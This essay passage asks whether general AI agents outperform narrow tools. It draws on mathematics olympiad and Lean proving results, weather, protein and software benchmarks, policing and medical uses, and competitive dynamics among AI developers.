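An agent can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to the nearest degree, where a material melts between 0 and 1,000 °C. It would need a thousand or more measurements at random temperatures, but only ten if each measurement halves the remaining range, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε).

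He extends the idea to many other choices, including which part of an input to examine, how long to compute and how to design the network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had not appeared in human games.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, because an agent can decline to act and do whatever the tool would have done. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also covers only the best achievable performance and leaves out the agent's cost and danger.

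Recent progress supports much of the learning argument. Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who attributed a 2025 result in mathematics to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to more computation when answering. But most of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside a computer. A program can decide how long to think, or which example to study next, without permission to send emails or move money. A developer who restricts only a system's access to the outside world can therefore keep many of these gains. The argument is a stronger objection to designs like Scientist AI, which rule out training a system to pursue outcomes.

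### Mathematics

General models have quickly overtaken specialised ones in mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students attempt six problems worth 42 points in total. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points in 2024. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35. The South China Morning Post reports in *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* that both were general-purpose reasoning models working in ordinary language.

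*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a language model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to earn a perfect score at the contest, in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the same problems to four other systems. Three were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, a mathematics specialist. The specialist matched the general models, but the test can't show which system is best because all of them scored the maximum of 42.

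Formal proof allows a finer comparison. It should favour specialists, because code in the proof language Lean has to be exactly right and looks little like ordinary text. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model with no special training as a prover, in a loop with Lean's checker.

The LEAP program first has the model attempt a direct proof and revise it in response to Lean's error messages. If that fails, the model proposes smaller statements, called lemmas, and writes a proof that would work if they were true. Lean checks this outline. The model then assesses whether the lemmas are easier than the original problem, and the program repeats the process on each lemma. It saves every proven lemma for reuse.

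*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Claude Code, a general programming agent, connected to tools for working in Lean. Kung and colleagues compared both systems with specialised provers on the 2025 Putnam Competition, an undergraduate contest, and on 60 olympiad-style problems.

| System | Description | Putnam problems solved, of 12 | Easier olympiad set | Harder olympiad set |
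|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialised model, 128 attempts at each problem | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model, 128 attempts at each problem | 0 | 20% | 3.3% |
| Hilbert | Both of these models in a loop with Lean | 4 | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Aristotle | System with specialised proving components | 9 | 76.7% | 20% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | General programming agent with Lean tools | 12 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
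| LEAP | General model in a loop with Lean | 12 | 83.3% | 56.7% |

Another specialist system, from Axiom, also solved all 12 Putnam problems, though LEAP reported a total running time of 822 minutes against Axiom's 2,682.

The general model's advantage seems to come from its use of feedback. Gemini solved 36.6% of the easier set with one attempt and up to 20 rounds of corrections, compared with 20% with 128 separate attempts. The specialised Goedel-Prover did slightly worse with corrections, falling from 10% to 6.6%. Kung and colleagues suggest that reading error messages and revising a plan can matter as much as skill at writing proofs.

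The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because Goedel-Prover is also small, with 32 billion weights. It also doesn't show that narrow tools are obsolete. No system did well at geometry, which the researchers say is hard to express in Lean without additional geometry frameworks. They also think a specialised prover might help a general model with individual steps. LEAP itself depends on a narrow tool, Lean's checker, and the same general model solved none of the Putnam problems without it.

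### Weather, proteins and software

Specialised models have done better in fields where the data are physical measurements. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model alongside its conventional one, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. The AI model learned from decades of atmospheric records. A language model trained on text about storms has no comparable basis for predicting tomorrow's wind speed, but it can run the forecasting model and explain the result.

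In 2025 Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues described a team of AI agents, built on the general model GPT-4o, that planned the design of small antibody fragments against new variants of the coronavirus. The agents chose a version of AlphaFold and two other specialised programs to design and assess the candidates. Of 92 designs tested in the laboratory, two bound better to recent variants. AlphaFold still predicted structures better than GPT-4o, but the general agents decided how to use it. A narrow tool can therefore be the best in its field without keeping general agents out of it.

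General models lead in software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from public projects. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a general model, solved 80.9% of them in November 2025. Mistral reported 72.2% the next month for Devstral 2, a model made for programming. A company might accept this modest gap for a cheaper model whose weights it can download. But Devstral 2 is hardly narrow, since it has to handle requests in ordinary language about whatever the software is for.

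Skill at programming has also carried over to other work. Numina-Lean-Agent solved its 12 Putnam problems with the same Opus 4.5. Programming agents routinely use narrow tools, such as compilers and automated tests, for much the same reason that LEAP uses Lean.

Given these results, the common argument from early 2025 that general models did well in examinations but were not much use in practice no longer holds. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be hard to measure but apparently modest, and cited an estimate that generative AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours in August 2024. General agents can now do long and valuable pieces of work, so anyone defending limited systems needs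 a different argument.

### Narrow tools in high-stakes work

One such argument is that narrow tools are easier to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this argument about policing. A police force that buys a face-matching program can test it on pairs of photographs with known answers, count the errors, and compare the error rates for different ethnic groups. When a general model summarises a witness statement, there is no single right answer to score the summary against, and it may mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence is true.

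Human review also differs between the two cases. An officer can weigh a face match against other evidence without repeating the program's work. To find an omission in a summary, the officer has to read the whole statement, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save. In terms of Amdahl's law, a proper review keeps h large, so the force can't make the process much faster without reviewing less carefully.

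Relins and Birks therefore recommend a narrow tool wherever one suits the problem and can be built with the available data, methods and expertise. They recognise common exceptions: the training data may not exist, the task may be too new, or development may cost too much. In those cases, the force should record why it needs a general system, so that it can't choose one merely for convenience.

Relins and Birks also count a product as general if it is built on a general model, however narrow its interface or instructions, and they count a longer process as general if a general model performs any step. Even an exception wouldn't allow immediate use, because they want police forces to pause operational use of general AI until researchers have established how it behaves in particular police tasks.

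The rule would probably exclude less than it seems to, since they expect no narrow tool to be viable in many cases. It also doesn't make narrow tools fair or accurate, and they acknowledge that such tools have a poor record in criminal justice. But if a tool is unfair, people are more likely to discover it when the tool is narrow. The obstacle is cost, because a narrow tool needs its own data and engineers, while a new use for a general model may need only a written instruction.

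Many organisations already act as if they followed the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour or future and make decisions about them, in areas including criminal risk, insurance and child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical models, usually regression, which combines a fairly small number of chosen factors in a formula people can read. None used modern neural networks of the kind behind chatbots.

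They attribute this largely to safety, and cite a program from the company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from the doctor's own diagnosis. The program failed despite being narrow, but its task was so well defined that hospitals could count the cases it missed, which would be much harder for a system that gave general medical advice.

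The survey shows what institutions were using, not necessarily what works best. Some may have kept a simple model because replacing it was too much trouble. Relins and Birks report that public services now face strong pressure to adopt general models and staff often start using them on their own initiative.

Medicine is a more encouraging example. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. It also had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. A hospital can evidently use AI heavily without removing its specialists, at least where mistakes can cause serious harm and regulators supervise medical devices.

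### When one developer holds back

A company that builds only limited systems may lose customers to one that builds general ones. Suppose six companies could build a dangerous general system, and one decides not to. If each of the other five has an independent 50% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. In the other 97% or so of cases, at least one of them builds the system, and the cautious company has given up revenue and perhaps influence.

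The decisions may not be independent, though. If one company's public restraint raised each rival's chance of holding back to 80%, the chance that all five did so would rise to about 33%. Restraint can also delay a dangerous system even if it doesn't prevent it. But a permanent stopping point can't depend on either effect, because it fails as soon as one capable developer ignores it. Supporters of a stopping point, such as Aguirre, therefore want rules that bind everyone.

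According to Goldman, Bengio says that many leaders of the major labs share his concerns, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good. He suspects motivated reasoning, in which people avoid thoughts that threaten their view of themselves. The belief could be correct for a single company, but it becomes self-defeating when every company holds it, because each creates the competition that the others cite as their reason to continue.

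Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about races, which they think occur within particular industries and need industry-specific rules. Their main example is self-driving cars, a market where safety helped companies compete. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and had better safety results than Cruise, which expanded more aggressively. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

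The lesson applies best when people can see the harm quickly and trace it to a product, as with a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where the harm is hard to attribute and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. General AI has uses of both kinds. For loss of control, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider speculative, the damage might become irreversible before the market could punish a careless company.

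A stepping stone has to be ready while people can still use it to make stronger systems safer. It doesn't have to outsell general systems, and a single well-funded group could build it without anyone else's agreement. Goldman reports that Bengio is increasingly confident of finishing "in a reasonable number of years", before other companies' systems become powerful enough for misalignment to cause terrible problems. General agents are already in wide use, so a limited system finished now could only supervise them or help with their successors. Rules that slowed development of the most powerful general systems would therefore help a stepping stone as well as a stopping point.

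### Whether good tools weaken the demand

Another way to ease the competition would be to make general AI less attractive. *Satisf-AI*, an essay from an online forum, discusses how people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building one. It divides those benefits into new inventions, completed tasks and good decisions.

For inventions, the essay suggests large automated laboratories in which simple algorithms choose the next experiment and better software helps researchers direct the work. For tasks, it suggests redesigning jobs to suit simple machines, as one restaurant has done with robots, instead of building a machine that can do any job. For decisions, which are harder, it proposes transparent rules of thumb and markets in which people bet on the results of a policy, but concedes that competition may still produce sophisticated agents in some fields. If tools met most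 needs, companies would have less reason to hurry and researchers would have more time.

The essay also argues that many narrow systems will stay simple because extra complexity is expensive. Its example is film recommendations, which may not justify vastly more computation. But YouTube's more agent-like recommender was well worth the cost, which suggests that the extra complexity can be justified for a company with enough users.

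So far, good specialised tools haven't noticeably reduced the demand for general AI. AlphaFold has been freely available since 2021, yet companies have kept spending heavily on general models. This evidence is incomplete, because nobody has built excellent tools for most office work. But in mathematics and software, where good specialised systems existed, developers still built general ones, and these often performed better.

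This is partly because a tool can either substitute for general AI or complement it. A weather model is a substitute when a farmer needs only the forecast. Lean is a complement because it makes a general model far better at proofs, which gives mathematicians more reason to use one. A tool is more likely to replace general AI when its output is the end result the user wants. When someone still has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer, a better tool also makes an agent that can use it more valuable. *Satisf-AI* offers the least help with those decisions.
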